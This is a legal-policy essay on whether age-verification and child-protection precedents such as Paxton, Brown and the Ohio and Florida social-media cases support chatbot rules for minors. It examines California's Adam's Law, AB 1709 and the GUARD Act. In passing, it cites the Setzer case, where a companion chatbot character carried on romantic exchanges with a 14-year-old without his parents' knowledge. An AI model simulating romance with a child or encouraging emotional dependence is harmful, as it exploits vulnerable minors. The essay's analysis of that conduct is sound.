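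## Rules that protect minors: Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton and its reach

Many of the strictest chatbot duties, including California's audits, apply only to users under 18. Legislators expect judges to let a state do more to protect a 14-year-old than an adult. The Supreme Court has allowed this for sexual material but not for violent video games. Federal appeals courts have recently become more willing to allow it for social media.

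### Violent games and sexual websites

States can keep some sexual material from children even though adults have a right to see it. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a shopkeeper who had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old. It held that a state may define obscenity more broadly for children.

California tried to treat violence like sexual material by forbidding shops to sell or rent violent video games to minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas" that children encounter. Separate rules for children had a long history for sexual material but not for violence, which has long appeared in children's stories such as Grimms' fairy tales.

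California also admitted that it could not show that the games directly harmed children. According to the summary in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the state's studies found small correlations at best, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. California argued that the law helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children. Scalia doubted that punishing people who speak to children without their parents' consent was a proper way to help parents.

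*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) again concerned sexual material. Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains that Texas requires commercial websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is "sexual material harmful to minors." In 2004 the Supreme Court had held that a federal law with a similar aim was probably unconstitutional because it burdened adults too much. The Court applied a less strict test to the Texas law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

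Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that children have no right to see this material, so a state may keep it from them and demand proof of age to do so. Adults can still see it after proving their age, a burden he considered incidental, so he applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that ordinary doctrine required strict scrutiny because the law hinders adults from viewing speech they have a right to see, and does so because of its content (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

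### Why talk about suicide is different

Thomas's reasoning works only if children have no right to the material. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* highlights the Court's new phrase for such material, "partially protected speech," which adults may see but children may not. A conversation about suicide or sadness is not sexual, and states have no comparable tradition of keeping those subjects from children. Teenagers, for example, read *The Bell Jar* and discuss suicide in health class.

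To extend *Paxton* to such conversations, a state would have to identify something else that children have no right to hear. It could argue that nobody has a right to urge a child to die or explain how to do it, and cite the old laws against encouraging suicide that Justice Gorsuch mentioned at the *Chiles* argument. That might justify keeping children away from a chatbot that regularly did those things, but not requiring an age check for every conversation about despair, because most of those conversations are lawful for children too.

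The burden on adults is also different. Thomas called proof of age a modest burden, but the adult in the late-night example may not have an identity document at hand, or may not want to attach one to a message saying that life is no longer worth living. If they give up, they might lose the only conversation they were willing to have that night, which is a more serious loss than the entertainment someone misses by giving up on a pornographic site.

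A state could avoid *Paxton* by arguing that its law regulates a product's features, regardless of the content the product delivers. States have recently won in two appeals courts with versions of that argument.

### Appeals courts on children and social media

Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit reversed a judgment that had blocked the law, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion.

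Judge Eric Clay thought the law was content-based, partly because it exempts comment sections on established news sites. He applied strict scrutiny and held that the law survived. He distinguished *Brown* because Ohio was not restricting any subject and had better evidence. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without reaching that question, because NetChoice had not analyzed the law's full range of applications as *Moody* requires. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented and would have held that the law failed strict scrutiny. The decision is a weaker precedent than its result suggests, because only one of the three judges concluded that the law survived strict scrutiny.

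The evidence was mixed. One study in the record drew on Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges, which was associated with increases of 9 percent in depression and 12 percent in anxiety over the baseline. This is stronger evidence than California had in *Brown*, but it concerns college students rather than children. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection" where *Brown* required a direct causal link. The criticism is fair, since Clay conceded that much of the evidence showed only correlation.

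Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of children who use its members' platforms, because the companies profit from the attention that Ohio considers harmful. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway had let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights. If other courts follow the Sixth Circuit, a company with no good claim that a chatbot's words are its own expression could lose a case about minors before the court considers the law's effect on them. Ritz thought the companies' interests overlapped with the children's, and that children face obstacles to suing for themselves, such as the cost. A company might solve the problem by finding a teenager willing to join the suit.

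The Eleventh Circuit went further on October 14, when it let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14 on social media platforms with addictive features. It found that the law probably restricts speech "in a content-neutral manner," as quoted in Buchanan's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). The court observed that Truth Social was as likely to be affected as Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). A day later, the court lifted an injunction against a Georgia law that makes platforms verify every user's age and get parental permission for accounts held by children under 16, according to MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026). The Georgia ruling also affects adults, who must prove their age even to use sites that are not pornographic.

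Other judges have ruled the opposite way. NetChoice has won against similar laws in Arkansas and Louisiana, according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. In August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a Mississippi law on age checks and parental consent was probably unconstitutional, but he agreed to leave it in force during the lawsuit. A year later, an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a parental-consent law in Tennessee (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*, 2026).

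Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt considers the Ohio decision proof that *Paxton*'s influence is spreading beyond pornography (Masnick and Gellis). That may be true of judges' attitudes, but Clay applied strict scrutiny, not *Paxton*'s less demanding test. Whether that test extends to social media remains unsettled.

### The challenge to California's AB 1709

California's AB 1709, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, will test the argument about product features. From January 2027, social media companies must either stop offering users under 16 "addictive" features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, or keep those users off their platforms. Lecher reported Newsom as saying that parents "can't compete with the engineering."

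Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate suits against California's teen social media law in the first week of November 2026. Meta accuses California in its complaint of becoming "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, 2026). The companies argue that choosing which video to show next is an editorial decision and that the law overrides parents' choices (The Dispute Index, *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits*, 2026). They also invoke Section 230 (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*).

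The argument fits recommendation systems better than autoplay. A recommendation system selects posts, which *Moody* treated as expressive when a platform applies its own content standards, while autoplay starts the next video whatever it contains. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of an earlier California law on personalized feeds for minors, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. It did block a rule requiring platforms to hide the number of "likes" on posts by default, which it considered content-based. Meta, Google and TikTok may therefore win on only some features.

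The same division is useful for chatbots. A rule that limits how long a child can talk to a chatbot resembles a rule on autoplay, while a rule about what the chatbot says is much closer to a rule on editing.

### Barring minors from companion chatbots

The simplest proposal is to keep children off companion chatbots entirely. The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. The bill defines AI companions partly by whether they simulate friendship or emotional interaction.

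California did not go that far, but Adam's Law may lead some operators to exclude children anyway. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), an operator that bars minors must still check ages and publish a description of its method, but it is exempt from almost everything else in the law, including the risk assessment, the audits and the crisis protocol for children. A small company might decide that serving teenagers is not worth the expense of meeting those requirements.

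A state defending a ban would point to Sewell Setzer, whose parents could not see what the Daenerys character was writing to him. It would add that children are less able than adults to remember that an affectionate character is software, and cite the Florida decision to show that an age limit can be content-neutral. But Florida's law defines the platforms it covers by features such as addictive design. A law that defines companions by their emotional conversation depends much more on what the chatbot says, so *Brown* is harder to avoid.

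The ban would also seriously harm some children. A 15-year-old who is being abused at home, or who is gay and expects to be thrown out, may be afraid to ask an adult for help and unwilling to call a hotline from a shared bedroom. Ohio's law at least lets a parent consent, but that does not help a child whose parent is the danger. The Ohio record also included research suggesting that limited, supervised use of social media may be better for some older teenagers than none. If chatbots have similar effects, that would support a time limit better than a ban. But they may not, and the Therabot trial does not settle the question because its participants were adults.

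Age checks would also affect adults. As introduced, the GUARD Act would require an account and proof of age to use chatbots generally, so it would apply to the adult in the late-night example. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* similarly argues that Ohio's limits on children force everyone to prove their age. The burden depends heavily on the method of checking. Ohio's lawyer, for example, told the trial court that the state would accept users' own statements of age.

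California chose a less burdensome method. An operator normally asks the user's operating system or app store for an age bracket, so an adult should not have to send the chatbot company an identity document. An operator can also skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. Adults would then face the children's time limits until the operator actually knew that they were adults. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited adults to buying books fit for children. An adult whose conversation ended after an hour could make a similar complaint, although the state would reply that the operator chose this option.

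### Limits on simulated emotion and long sessions

Adam's Law limits both how long children can use companion chatbots and what the chatbots can say. From July 2027, a child's session is limited to one hour by default, and total daily use to two hours. The chatbot may not send push notifications. By default, it also may not use earlier conversations to shape later ones, though the memory rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

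The time limits are the easier part to defend. They apply whatever the child is discussing, so a court could apply intermediate scrutiny. The state could argue that long sessions interfere with sleep and school, and that parents can extend the limit. However, the limits make no exception for a child in crisis. A 16-year-old who starts to describe a suicide plan after 55 minutes has five minutes left, and if no parent's account is linked, nobody can change the setting. The operator must still offer a referral to a crisis service, but an exception for such conversations would make the limits easier to justify.

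The limits on words are more exposed. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
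- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern

These rules address the dangers in Setzer's case more directly than a crisis protocol does. An operator that blocked simulated romance would probably have prevented his last exchange with the Daenerys character, which a detector might have missed. Parents can reasonably want such rules, and a company can say little in favor of a chatbot that simulates romance with a 14-year-old.

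Even so, most of the list restricts speech because of its message. A ban on claiming to be human is safe when the claim deceives the child. The rule on emotional support is much riskier because it lets a chatbot discourage a child's reliance on it but not encourage that reliance, and *Chiles* makes such one-sided rules suspect. *Paxton* helps defend only the restrictions on sexual content. Clay's opinion does not help much either, because he upheld Ohio's law on the ground that it left children free to see any subject. He added that he was not endorsing censorship of information about medical services.

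The rule could also make chatbots colder than legislators intended. Suppose a lonely 13-year-old writes, "You're the only one I can talk to." A good reply might be, "I'm glad you told me, and I'd like to help you find someone else to talk to as well." A cautious operator might cut the first half to avoid encouraging reliance. California protects some useful replies by allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe situations. It also requires only reasonable measures, so one bad reply would not necessarily break the law.

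### Telling parents about suicidal thoughts

Unlike the law in *Brown*, a duty to notify parents does not restrict the speech a child can receive. Adam's Law requires an operator to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. When a threat is credible and imminent but the child has not yet been hurt, the operator can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead. Clay's reasoning supports the state here, because he accepted that a parent's involvement can itself reduce harm, even if the state takes no position on what the child should read. A parent who learns of a suicide plan can do things a chatbot cannot, such as removing a gun or sitting with the child through the night.

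The law may harm children earlier, by discouraging them from confiding at all. It requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. The warning is accurate, but it covers "potential risks," a much lower threshold than an imminent threat. A teenager who reads it may conclude that a parent will hear about any mention of sadness, and so say nothing.

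California already lets children 12 or older consent to outpatient counseling if they are mature enough, and counselors may leave parents out when involving them would be inappropriate. Adam's Law has a similar exception for alerts that risk serious harm to the child, but a counselor can ask about the family before deciding, while a chatbot operator may have only a few messages to go on. If a child has a violent father but has not mentioned him, the exception cannot protect them, and the crisis line is the safer choice.
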